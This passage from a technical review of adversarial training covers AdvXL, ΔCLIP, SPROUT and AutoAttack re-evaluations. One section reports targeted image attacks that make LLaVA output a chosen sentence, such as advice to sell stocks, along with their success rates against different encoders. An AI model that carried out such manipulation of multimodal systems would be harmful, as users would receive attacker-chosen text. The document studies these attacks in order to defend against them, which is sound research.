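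$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\frac{e^{h_i^{T}\cdot h_i^{I}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{h_i^{T}\cdot h_j^{I}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{h_i^{I}\cdot h_i^{T}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{h_i^{I}\cdot h_j^{T}/\tau}}\right]$$

n is the number of pairs in the batch, and h_i^I and h_i^T are the outputs for image i and its caption, both scaled to length one. Their dot product is the matching score, and τ controls how strongly differences in score affect the probabilities. The first fraction is the probability of picking the right image for a caption, and the second is the probability of picking the right caption for an image.

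Suppose a picture of a dog scores 0.30 with its own caption and 0.10 and 0.05 with two other captions, and τ is 0.07. The probability of the right caption is then 92%. If an attack alters the pixels until the scores are 0.20, 0.18 and 0.05, that probability drops to 54%. The attack searches for pixel changes that raise this loss, leaving the captions unchanged, and training then updates the image encoder to lower it.

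The text encoder also stays frozen. It comes from an earlier, ordinary run of CLIP-style training, so AdvXL uses very little compute on it, and the image encoder has a fixed target. The text encoder's size hardly affected robustness with a ViT-L/16 image encoder, where accuracy against PGD-20 was 62.2% or 62.3% for all three sizes tested.

AdvXL used two datasets of image-caption pairs. LAION-400M has 400 million, only lightly filtered, and DataComp-1B has about 1.3 billion, selected from 12.8 billion.

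### What the shortcuts cost

Wang and colleagues tested each shortcut on ViT-B/16, the smallest network in the study, using ImageNet alone. Every run in the table ended with fine-tuning at full size, and the compute column covers only the first stage.

| First-stage images | Compute | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against PGD-20 at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size, 224 pixels | 1 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
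| Shrunk to 160 pixels | 0.5 | 74.7% | 53.9% |
| Shrunk to 112 pixels | 0.25 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Shrunk to 96 pixels | 0.18 | 70.0% | 49.9% |
| One block with a quarter of the patches | 0.25 | 70.6% | 49.3% |
| A random quarter of the patches | 0.25 | 67.3% | 46.5% |

Training on images shrunk to 112 pixels takes a quarter of the compute and lowers robust accuracy by 2.0 points and clean accuracy by 2.5. Shrinking works much better than discarding patches, probably because a small image still shows the whole scene.

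Extra attack steps in the first stage made almost no difference to robust accuracy after fine-tuning, which was 52.5% with one step, 52.6% with two and 52.5% with three. Three steps take twice the compute of one, and clean accuracy fell from 73.0% with one step to 71.8% with three.

Fine-tuning mattered far more. Without it, the network trained on 112-pixel images reached 68.5% clean accuracy and 39.3% against PGD-20. Fine-tuning with PGD-3 added 4.5 and 13.2 points. Most of the robustness gain seems to come from the full-size images rather than the stronger attack. Fine-tuning with PGD-1 already gave 50.6% against PGD-20, a gain of 11.3 points. Going from one step to three added another 1.9 points but lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 73.0%.

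Wang and colleagues say fine-tuning takes about 60% as much compute as the first stage, but the image counts in their scaling runs suggest it takes more. By the K+1 rule, fine-tuning on 38.4 million images takes the equivalent of 154 million full-size passes, while the first stage on 256 million small images takes 128 million. So on ImageNet alone, the "short" fine-tuning stage uses over half of the total compute. In the run with 5.12 billion images, it uses about 7% as much as the first stage, so the design is useful mainly when the dataset is huge.

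The ablations also keep the perturbation budget at 4/255, where single-step training on ImageNet had not collapsed in earlier work either. A one-step first stage could well be riskier at 8/255, where catastrophic overfitting is common on CIFAR-10.

### More images, larger networks, longer training

The next table shows results for AdvXL as it is scaled up. All runs end with the same 38.4 million ImageNet images at full size, and robust accuracy is again measured against PGD-20 at 4/255. ImageNet-21K is the larger parent collection of ImageNet, with about 13 million images in 19,000 classes.

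| Network | Data added to ImageNet | First-stage images | Compute (10¹⁹ operations) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | none | 256 million | 0.5 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | none | 256 million | 1.7 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | none | 256 million | 5.7 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 1.7 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 3.4 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
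| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 8.1 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 8.8 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 38.6 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

A larger network needs more data to justify its extra compute. On ImageNet alone, moving from ViT-L to ViT-H more than tripled the compute but raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 points. With ImageNet-21K, the same change raised it by 2.2 points.

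More varied training images help even when the network sees no more images in total. The two ViT-L runs with 256 million first-stage images took the same compute, and the one that used ImageNet-21K was 1.4 points more robust and 1.0 point more accurate on clean images. Training longer on this larger set added another 2.2 points of robustness, whereas Wang and colleagues found diminishing gains from longer training on ImageNet alone.

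The last two rows are harder to interpret because the network, dataset and schedule change together. From the first row to the last, compute rises 77-fold and robust accuracy rises 15.7 points, or about 2.5 points per doubling of compute, and the gains had not levelled off. Other studies also find steady but slow growth. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves of this kind for CIFAR-10. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* tested 36 vision models with attacks such as random noise and masks, and found that robustness grows with the logarithm of data volume and model size.

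The best architecture also changes with scale. Trained on ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B/16 (54.2% against 52.5%), but with LAION-400M added, ConvNeXt-L trailed ViT-L/16 by 3.7 points. Swin, the previous record holder, could not be trained on the small images without changes to its architecture, because its last layers would have had a 3 by 3 feature grid, smaller than their 7 by 7 attention window.

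### The ImageNet record

The largest network, ViT-g/14, has 1.01 billion weights. Trained on DataComp-1B and then ImageNet, it reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The previous best, a Swin-L trained on ImageNet alone with about a twelfth of the compute, reached 78.9% and 59.6%. Clean and robust accuracy rose together, whereas raising the weight of the TRADES penalty improves robust accuracy at the expense of clean accuracy.

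AdvXL also resisted kinds of changes it had not trained on. Its accuracy was 70.4% when the Euclidean size of the change was limited to 2, and 46.7% when the sum of the absolute pixel changes was limited to 75. These results are 14.2 and 12.9 points above those of the best earlier networks, which had also trained only against the per-pixel limit.

Increasing model size helped less among the largest models. A ViT-H/14 trained with the same data and schedule reached the same clean accuracy and 69.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, so the larger model took 60% more compute to gain 1.2 points of robust accuracy.

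Wang and colleagues estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about twenty times the compute they used, or 250 times that of the previous best. Their own settings imply a factor of about nine, because an 84×84 image has a seventh of the area of a full-size one and PGD-2 takes three passes where PGD-3 takes four. Even then, the full version would have taken around a hundred times the compute of Swin-L, which is too much for an academic budget.

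The highest ImageNet result at this budget now appears to be 71.54% under AutoAttack, from *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025). They added synthetic images to the training set, which earlier attempts on ImageNet had done with little success. As they scaled up, the training loss started to oscillate, which led to adversarial overfitting, where a network keeps getting more robust on its training images while its robustness on new images declines. They attribute part of their result to strategies that dampen the oscillation. The lead over AdvXL is half a point, or about 27 images in a 5,000-image test like the one AdvXL used, so the two results are practically equal. Wu and colleagues show a second way to reach 71%, using generated images instead of a billion captioned ones.

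In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues investigate whether synthetic training images resemble the benchmark's test images so closely that they inflate robustness scores. If they do, some of the gain from synthetic data would not carry over to images unlike the test set.

RobustBench does little to settle the order. The list of ImageNet models that Croce and colleagues distribute with it has a Swin-L at the top with 59.68% and includes neither AdvXL nor the network of Wu and colleagues, though the full leaderboard has somewhat more models. Anyone who takes the list's top score as the state of the art would underestimate it by about twelve points.

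### Robust image encoders inside multimodal models

A multimodal model such as LLaVA passes an image through an encoder, usually CLIP's, and a language model uses the result to answer questions about the image. An attacker who can alter the image can therefore change what the model writes. AdvXL's first stage trains a CLIP-style image encoder, which is a natural replacement for the model's original encoder.

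Earlier defences took OpenAI's finished CLIP model and gave it a short round of adversarial training on ImageNet. TeCoA trains it to keep matching attacked images to the right class names, and FARE to keep its outputs close to those of the original model. In contrast, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, a team that shares two members with AdvXL, trained a CLIP model adversarially from the start on DataComp-1B. They call it ΔCLIP, and used three stages:

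| Stage | Image size | Attack | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 pixels | PGD-2 at 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 pixels | PGD-3 at 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 pixels | PGD-4 at 8/255 | 128 million |

The first stage uses 89% of the images but, by the K+1 rule, only about half of the compute. As in AdvXL, the text encoder was frozen after ordinary training.

Without any training on ImageNet labels, ΔCLIP reached 74.8% accuracy on clean ImageNet images, close to the 76.6% of OpenAI's model. Under two of AutoAttack's PGD variants at 4/255, its accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 42.5% for TeCoA, 35.4% for FARE and 0% for OpenAI's model. The gap was much wider on some other kinds of picture, such as the car photographs in Stanford Cars, where ΔCLIP reached 88.0% under attack and FARE 12.7%. Wang and colleagues think the short fine-tuning used for TeCoA and FARE overfits to ImageNet.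 Part of the gap must also come from model size, since ΔCLIP is a ViT-H and the others are smaller ViT-L models. ΔCLIP did badly on satellite images, with 5.0% accuracy under attack and 37.8% on clean images, well below the 61.4% clean accuracy of OpenAI's model.

Wang and colleagues then put ΔCLIP into LLaVA. In one version, they also trained LLaVA itself on images altered to make it predict the wrong next word. The table shows results for captioning on COCO, a set of everyday photographs, and question answering on VQAv2. The captioning score, CIDEr, measures how closely a caption matches those written by people, and higher is better.

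| Image encoder in LLaVA | Captioning, clean | Captioning, attack at 8/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 121.7 | 2.6 | 71.5% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 106.8 | 30.4 | 66.4% | 20.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 120.1 | 76.4 | 74.8% | 41.1% |
| ΔCLIP, with LLaVA trained on attacks at 8/255 | 108.6 | 81.3 | 69.5% | 52.4% |

Replacing the encoder provided most of the robustness and barely lowered performance on clean images. Training LLaVA on attacks raised its question-answering score under attack by 11.3 points but lowered its score on clean images by 5.3. With training attacks at 4/255, the gain on the same test was only 2.8 points, so it depends heavily on the size of the training attacks.

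They also tried targeted attacks, which alter a picture to make the model output a chosen sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks. With a budget of 16/255, which leaves visible traces, the attack succeeded in all 60 attempts against OpenAI's encoder, 65% of attempts against FARE, and two of 60 against the most robust version.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, built versions of LLaVA around different vision encoders, including AdvXL's own networks. They attacked each version at 8/255 with a sequence of PGD attacks of increasing precision. Average captioning scores across two datasets were 1.1 with OpenAI's CLIP, 13.0 with FARE, 32.9 with AdvXL's finished ViT-H classifier and 34.4 with its finished ViT-g classifier.

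The best results came from AdvXL encoders that skipped fine-tuning on ImageNet. For ViT-H, skipping it raised the average under attack from 32.9 to 44.2, and the clean average was 100.0, practically the same as with OpenAI's CLIP. Fine-tuning also seems to have removed much of the encoder's ability to read, since clean accuracy on questions about text in pictures was 21.0% with it and 42.3% without it. Although this stage gave AdvXL its ImageNet record, it is better left out when the encoder will feed a language model.

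Malik and colleagues conclude that adversarial training on images paired with text is what matters, and that scale alone is not enough. Their evidence for the second claim is weak, because the only encoder trained without captions that they built into LLaVA was a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. Both the network and its dataset were smaller, the dataset by far, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the kind of data from that of the amount. They included three more networks trained without captions in a preliminary test of the encoders without a language model, but those had also trained only on ImageNet. The runs with and without fine-tuning are better evidence that training on ImageNet classes narrows what an encoder retains.

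Both studies found that adversarial training of LLaVA fails when its image encoder is not already robust. Wang and colleagues report that the model broke down completely. Malik and colleagues found that the average clean captioning score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and the model gained no robustness. Starting from a robust encoder, the same training raised question-answering accuracy under attack from 25.9% to 30.2%. It worked best when the encoder stayed frozen. Updating the encoder as well cut the captioning score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1, presumably because a short run damages the robustness gained in the long first stage.

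They also tried adding random noise to the picture before the model processes it, a defence that needs no training. This raised the ordinary LLaVA's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, even when the attacker knew about the noise and averaged over it. Malik and colleagues do not claim that the defence holds against an attacker who knows it fully, and RobustBench does not accept randomised defences.

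### Who can run training at this scale

Wang and colleagues describe runs like AdvXL's as taking thousands of TPU- or GPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI processor). The two large ImageNet runs of 2018 took about 300 GPU-days each, on much slower hardware. ΔCLIP took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, or about 1,800 chip-days, since the 512 refers to cores and each chip has two. Adversarially training LLaVA afterwards took a day and a half on 32 GPUs.

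A large AI company would regard 1,800 chip-days as a small experiment, but few university groups can pay for that much computing themselves. The AdvXL team did not pay for it themselves either. They acknowledge computing support from Google's TPU Research Cloud, Google's research credits and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and a gift from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker.

In practice, a few groups run the first stage and others build on their weights. The project's code page, UCSC-VLAA's *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), provides both record-setting networks under a permissive licence, with scripts to rerun the PGD and AutoAttack tests. Malik and colleagues started from the public weights, so they needed no web-scale training of their own. This works well for groups that want the same protection. A group that wants a first stage at 8/255, or protection against a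 different kind of change to the image, has to repeat the whole run.

The compute required also limits how thoroughly the method has been tested. One attack step in the first stage worked as well as three for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, the setting that needed the least compute in the study. The record-setting networks used two steps and 84-pixel images, and checking whether those were the best choices would take several more runs of thousands of accelerator-days each.

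## Training without an attack: SPROUT

Every method covered so far generates adversarial examples during training, even if the attack takes a single step or starts late. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2020) propose training without them in *Self-Progressing Robust Training* (SPROUT). Their main complaint is speed, since a PGD-7 epoch took about ten times as long as an ordinary one on their hardware. They also argue that adversarial training ties a network to the attack used in training, leaving it weaker against other kinds of change, and that it works well only in wide networks. SPROUT instead makes the training labels harder to fit and adjusts them as the network learns.

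### Label smoothing

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a score and converts the scores into probabilities. An ordinary training label puts 1 on the correct class and 0 on the rest. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to each score is p − q, where p is the predicted probability of that class and q is its entry in the label. For the correct class this is p − 1, which reaches zero only if the predicted probability is 1. Training therefore keeps pushing the correct score further above the others even after the prediction is correct.

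Label smoothing, which *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) introduced, gives training a point at which to stop. With K classes and a smoothing parameter α, the new label is

$$\tilde{y}=(1-\alpha)\,y+\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

*Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023) gives an example with three classes and α = 0.3, where label smoothing changes the label (1, 0, 0) to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The loss is lowest when the network predicts those probabilities, which happens when the correct score is ln 8, or about 2.1, above each of the other two. If the gap grows beyond that, training shrinks it. Label smoothing was originally meant to improve ordinary accuracy, and on ImageNet, α = 0.1 lowered the error rate by about 0.2 points.

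The link between label smoothing and robustness comes from *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019). Adversarial training produces networks with small gaps between class scores, and label smoothing produces small gaps without an attack. But an attack succeeds once it closes the gap, so smaller gaps help only if the scores also become less sensitive to pixel changes by an even larger factor.

### Labels drawn from a learned distribution

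Ordinary label smoothing spreads the same small amount over every class from start to finish. SPROUT lets training choose how to spread it. It draws each label at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces lists of K positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$\tilde{y}\sim\mathrm{Dirichlet}\big((1-\alpha)\,y+\alpha\beta\big)$$

β is a list of K positive numbers, one per class, and all training examples share it. While the weights move to lower the loss, β moves to raise it.

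A Dirichlet distribution has one parameter per class. The ratios between the parameters set the average label, and their total sets how much single draws vary around it. On average, class k gets the share

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{y}_k]=\frac{(1-\alpha)\,y_k+\alpha\beta_k}{(1-\alpha)+\alpha\sum_j\beta_j}$$

Cheng and colleagues set α to 0.01, but the amount of smoothing depends as much on the size of β as on α. With ten classes and every entry of β equal to 1, the correct class gets 91.7% of the label on average, about the same as ordinary smoothing at α = 0.09. If every entry were 10, it would get only 55%. The written objective puts no upper limit on β, whereas PGD training limits the perturbation with a budget. Keeping the labels usable therefore depends on the small α and the learning rate for β.

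Single draws also vary much more than smoothed labels. In the same ten-class case, the correct class keeps more than 99% of the label in about two thirds of draws, but less than half in about 6%.

Updating β requires a gradient through a random draw from a Dirichlet distribution. For a normal distribution, this gradient is easy to compute because a draw is the mean plus a multiple of fixed noise. The Dirichlet distribution has no such convenient formula, so SPROUT uses the method from *Implicit Reparameterization Gradients* (2018), which keeps a draw at the same position within the distribution and calculates how much its value changes when the parameters change slightly.

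Cheng and colleagues say that the Dirichlet distribution accounts for correlations between labels, which uniform smoothing ignores. After training on CIFAR-10, they multiplied the entries of β for each pair of classes. The products were relatively high among airplane, automobile, ship and truck, and relatively low among bird, cat, deer and dog. This shows that β did not stay uniform, but it is weak evidence of learned correlations, because the product is high for any two classes that both have large entries. There is also only one β, so a picture of a cat gets the same addition to its label as a picture of a truck, and the method cannot represent the resemblance between cats and dogs.

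### Noise and mixed images

SPROUT also changes the images in two ways that need no gradient. One is to add random Gaussian noise to every pixel value, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 25/255, or about three times the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget, but the noise is not chosen to fool the model.

The other change is Mixup, from Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, a different team from the ones behind TRADES, YOPO and DAT. Mixup blends two training images and blends their labels in the same proportion:

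$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

SPROUT draws the weight λ from a Beta distribution set so that λ is usually close to 0 or 1. In about two thirds of pairs, one image makes up at least 90% of the blend. Training on blends encourages the network's output to change linearly between examples, and the gradients with respect to the image are smaller there.

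Mixup takes almost no extra computing and raises clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it lowered the error of a ResNet-18 variant from 5.6% to 4.2%. Noise tends to lower clean accuracy, and in Zhang and colleagues' comparison a standard deviation of 0.1 raised the error from 5.5% to 6.4%. Mixup alone gives little robustness. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, it raised accuracy against FGSM from 9.3% to 24.8%, but accuracy against a ten-step version of the same attack rose only from 0.1% to 0.4%.

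### One update

The example below follows one pair of images through an update, with three classes in the order cat, dog, truck. It uses α = 0.1, ten times the value in the paper, so that the changes are large enough to see. β starts at (1, 1, 1).

1. SPROUT adds noise to a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog.
2. Mixup draws λ = 0.9. The training image is 90% cat and 10% dog, and its label is (0.9, 0.1, 0).
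3. SPROUT combines this label with β. The Dirichlet parameters are 0.9 × (0.9, 0.1, 0) + 0.1 × (1, 1, 1) = (0.91, 0.19, 0.10), which give an average label of (0.76, 0.16, 0.08). Suppose the draw is (0.80, 0.15, 0.05).
4. The network processes the mixed image and predicts (0.70, 0.25, 0.05). The loss is 0.64.
5. The gradient for the scores is the prediction minus the label, (−0.10, 0.10, 0). The weight update raises the cat score, lowers the dog score and leaves the truck score alone. A plain cat label would have pushed the cat score up three times as hard.
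6. Each unit of label costs −ln p, which is 0.36 for cat, 1.39 for dog and 3.00 for truck. Shifting some of the label to truck would raise the loss most. Averaged over the possible draws, the gradient for β is (−0.03, 0.05, 0.19). With a learning rate of 0.1, β becomes (0.997, 1.005, 1.019), and the next labels lean slightly more towards truck.

In real training, both gradients are averaged over a batch. As the last step shows, "harder" here means that β drifts towards the classes the network considers least likely. Cheng and colleagues found no significant improvement from updating β several times per batch instead of once.

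The algorithm box in the SPROUT paper swaps α and 1 − α. It draws labels from Dirichlet(αy + (1 − α)β), while the main text uses (1 − α)y + αβ. With α = 0.01, the formula in the box would give the true label a weight of 1% and make the labels nearly useless. The text must be right. Claim 4 of the US patent on the method, *Training robust machine learning models* (2022), has the same formula as the text, and Cheng and colleagues' remark that a large α makes the labels too uncertain only makes sense with that formula. The error remains in the version published at the AAAI conference in 2021.

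### Two min-max problems

Both SPROUT and PGD training set a minimisation against a maximisation:

$$\text{SPROUT:}\quad \min_\theta\ \max_\beta\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(\tilde{x}_i,\tilde{y}_i(\beta);\theta\big)\qquad\quad \text{PGD training:}\quad \min_\theta\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(x_i+\delta_i,y_i;\theta\big)$$

In PGD training the maximum is inside the sum, so the attack has to compute a separate perturbation for each image every time it comes up. For CIFAR-10 that means 3,072 numbers for each of 50,000 images, or about 154 million per epoch. SPROUT has its maximum outside the sum and uses a single β, chosen to raise the loss on all images together. For CIFAR-10, β is ten numbers, and it carries over from batch to batch.

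SPROUT saves computation, but a low SPROUT loss, unlike a low PGD loss, does not imply that the network resists attacks on its training images. The maximisation changes only labels, and random noise seldom points in the worst direction. The claim that harder labels make a network resist altered pixels therefore rests on experiments.

### Vicinity risk minimisation

Cheng and colleagues tie SPROUT to adversarial training through an older idea from learning theory. A developer wants low loss on the true distribution of images and labels but has only a finite set of examples. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average loss on those examples. Zhang and colleagues point out that a large network can do this by memorising them, so a low average loss is weak evidence of how the network behaves on other inputs.

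Vicinity risk minimisation, which Chapelle and colleagues proposed in 2000, replaces each example with a cloud of similar ones and minimises the average loss over all the clouds:

$$\min_f\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{(\tilde{x},\tilde{y})\sim\nu_i}\big[L(f(\tilde{x}),\tilde{y})\big]$$

ν_i describes which altered pairs (x̃, ỹ) count as neighbours of the training pair (x_i, y_i), and how likely each one is. If ν_i includes only the original pair, this is ordinary training. Chapelle and colleagues used Gaussian noise around each input, and Mixup uses points on the lines between examples. *Mixup Regularization* (2025) still presents Mixup and its variants in this way.

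Cheng and colleagues write many robust training methods as one cross-entropy loss on such altered pairs, with an optional function h that adjusts the label:

$$H(\tilde{x},\tilde{y},f)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log f(\tilde{x})_k\; h(\tilde{y})_k$$

The full version also allows adjusting the predicted probabilities, but none of the methods in this table do so. PGD(x) is the attacked copy of x, and u is the uniform label.

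| Method | Image used in training | Label used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | x | y |
| Gaussian noise | x plus noise | y |
| Label smoothing | x | (1 − α)y + αu |
| PGD training | PGD(x) | y |
| TRADES, as Cheng and colleagues write it | PGD(x) | (1 − α)y + αf(PGD(x)) |
| Mixup | blend of two images | blend of two labels |
| SPROUT | blend of two noisy images | Dirichlet draw around the blended label |

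The table shows clearly which ingredient each method changes, and it suggests combinations to try, but its TRADES row is wrong. The original TRADES penalty, from Zhang and colleagues, compares the predictions on the unaltered and attacked images. The row leaves out the unaltered image, and its extra term compares the attacked prediction with itself, which would reward the network for being confident on attacked images.

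PGD training also broadens the idea of a vicinity. In the original principle, a person decides in advance what counts as a neighbour, such as a slightly rotated photograph. In PGD training, the neighbour depends on the current weights and changes with every update. SPROUT's labels do too, through β. The framework is a useful common notation but does not predict which vicinity will make a network robust.

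### Results on CIFAR-10

Cheng and colleagues tested VGG-16, an older and fairly plain image classifier, and a Wide ResNet. For the Wide ResNet, they compared SPROUT with the official PGD training and TRADES networks. The attack was PGD with no target class and a budget of 0.03 (7.65/255, slightly below the usual 8/255).

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | PGD-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
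| VGG-16, ordinary | 93.34% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| VGG-16, PGD | 80.32% | 36.63% | 36.29% | 36.01% |
| VGG-16, TRADES | 84.85% | 38.81% | 38.21% | 37.95% |
| VGG-16, SPROUT | 89.15% | 62.24% | 58.93% | 57.9% |
| Wide ResNet, ordinary | 95.93% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide ResNet, PGD | 87.25% | 45.91% | 45.32% | 45.02% |
| Wide ResNet, TRADES | 84.92% | 56.23% | 56.13% | 55.96% |
| Wide ResNet, SPROUT | 90.56% | 66.23% | 64.58% | 64.30% |

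On the Wide ResNet, SPROUT beat PGD training by 20 percentage points and TRADES by 10 in accuracy under PGD-20, and it had higher clean accuracy than either. TRADES was a strong baseline, having won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge. These would be very strong results for a method that trains without adversarial examples, but the robust accuracies may well be too high because Cheng and colleagues did not run AutoAttack.

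SPROUT was also tested against other attacks. On adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary network, the SPROUT Wide ResNet reached 89.1%, against 85.8% for PGD training and 83.9% for TRADES. Those figures are close to each network's clean accuracy, so this test hardly separates the methods. Under a C&W attack that limits the Euclidean size of the change to 0.05, SPROUT reached 85.2%, PGD training 77.8% and TRADES 82.6%. This attack is far milder than the main test, since a change of that size alters a pixel value by only about a quarter of one 8-bit level on average.

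SPROUT was also more accurate than PGD training and TRADES on images with harmless changes. On images rotated by 10 degrees, it reached 86.0%, compared with 82.7% for PGD training and 80.8% for TRADES. On brightened images, it reached 88.3%, compared with 83.6% and 81.5%. Much of this lead comes from its higher clean accuracy. Rotation reduced the accuracy of both SPROUT and PGD training by 4.6 points, and converting the images to grey reduced SPROUT's accuracy by 8.9 points and PGD training's by 6.2. The ordinary network was more accurate than all three on every change.

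The claim about network width is less well supported. Cheng and colleagues describe SPROUT as less sensitive to width than adversarial training, but at the smallest width they compared, both methods stayed below 47% accuracy under PGD-20. SPROUT's lead of roughly 15 points appeared only in wider networks. This helps with scaling up, but not with making small networks robust.

### Training time

The paper gives the time for ten epochs on CIFAR-10 on a single GPU.

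| Training | VGG-16 | Wide ResNet | Wide ResNet, relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 147 s | 1,450 s | 1.0 |
| SPROUT | 272 s | 2,728 s | 1.9 |
| PGD-7 | 1,327 s | 14,246 s | 9.8 |
| Free training, m = 8 | 2,053 s | 20,653 s | 14.2 |
| TRADES | 1,933 s | 22,438 s | 15.5 |

SPROUT was 5.2 times as fast as PGD training and 8.2 times as fast as TRADES, and it could probably be faster. Cheng and colleagues attribute its extra time over ordinary training to one more backward pass for β. But β affects only the label, which is used after the network has made its prediction, so the gradient for β can be computed from the predicted probabilities without backpropagating through the network. A careful implementation should therefore take little longer than ordinary training.

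The reported time for free training is misleading because free training with m = 8 uses only an eighth as many epochs. Dividing the Wide ResNet time by eight gives about 2,580 seconds, slightly less than SPROUT's. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that free training may need fewer epochs, and the 2021 version omits the row. So SPROUT is much faster than multi-step training but has no clear speed advantage over free training or single-step training with a random start.

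The times also leave out the training of the starting network. Unless they say otherwise, Cheng and colleagues start SPROUT from a network that has already had ordinary training, which gave the best robustness at budgets of 0.02 and above. Starting from random weights or a TRADES network also worked well, but starting from a PGD-trained network did not bring the same benefit. A developer without a trained network must add the time for ordinary training, although it is the fastest part of any of these comparisons.

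### Results on ImageNet

Cheng and colleagues tested SPROUT on ImageNet with PGD attacks that each aim at one randomly chosen wrong class. These attacks are a mild test, like the targeted attacks in the 2018 ImageNet studies. Even the ordinary ResNet-152 kept 37% accuracy at a budget of 0.005, or about 1.3/255. The figures are not comparable with AutoAttack results such as AdvXL's.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Budget 0.005 | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.015 | Budget 0.02 |
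|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, ordinary | 78.31% | 37.13% | 9.14% | 2.12% | 0.78% |
| ResNet-152, SPROUT | 74.23% | 65.24% | 52.86% | 35.04% | 12.18% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.15% | 24.37% | 3.54% | 0.90% | 0.40% |
| ResNet-50, free training | 60.49% | 51.35% | 42.29% | 32.96% | 24.45% |
| ResNet-50, SPROUT | 61.23% | 51.69% | 38.14% | 25.98% | 18.52% |

On ResNet-152, SPROUT lowered clean accuracy by four points and raised robust accuracy by 33 points at a perturbation size of 0.015, close to 4/255. Training took 59,202 seconds, 1.9 times the 31,159 seconds for ordinary training, which is the same ratio as on CIFAR-10. Cheng and colleagues did not compare it with an adversarially trained ResNet-152 because training one would have taken too much compute.

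The ResNet-50 comparison is the only one on ImageNet against adversarial training, and SPROUT did worse at every budget above 0.005. At 0.015 it was seven points behind free training, with nearly equal clean accuracy. Its clean accuracy was also 13 points lower than with SPROUT on ResNet-152, although the two networks differ by only two points under ordinary training. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the settings, which they copied from ResNet-152 without tuning, did not suit the smaller network. That is plausible, but if so, SPROUT's settings may need a new search for each network, which would use up some of the time it saves.

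Later researchers have kept the idea of softening labels, but most still train with an attack. *Soften to Defend* (2024) refines the labels during adversarial training, mainly to reduce the loss of robustness late in training, and tests the result with AutoAttack. *Robust Classification by Coupling Data Mollification with Label Smoothing* (2024) does train without an attack, on noisy and blurred images, and smooths each label according to how badly the image is corrupted. SPROUT instead uses the same noise level and the same β for every image. SPROUT's official code page has been read-only since July 2024.

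## Whether cheaply won robustness survives stronger attacks

On CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet trained with SPROUT beat PGD training by nineteen points against PGD-200. Such a network may resist small changes to its input, or it may only be hard to attack by following its gradients, in which case an attacker who searches differently will break it. The same doubt applies to every method that saves computation on the attack used in training.

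The doubt is largely settled for methods that still attack the current model in the usual way. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on many published CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. The table compares some of their results with the numbers in the original papers.

| Training | Original paper | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| YOPO | 48.0% | 44.8% |
| FGSM, random start | 46.1% | 43.2% |
| Free training | 46.2% | 41.5% |
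| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 36.5% |
| Bilateral training | 66.9% | 26.9% |

Under stronger attacks, YOPO, free training and single-step training lost three to five points, about as much as full PGD training did. As long as a single-step run avoids catastrophic overfitting, its robustness is real and only slightly lower. Dynamic adversarial training also stays robust, but it loses its lead over PGD training. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, measured its robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 42.9%, compared with 44.5% for PGD training.

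The last three methods in the table lost 24 to 40 points. They also train on attacked images, but with softened labels. SPROUT relies on soft labels without attacked images.

### Gradient masking and its warning signs

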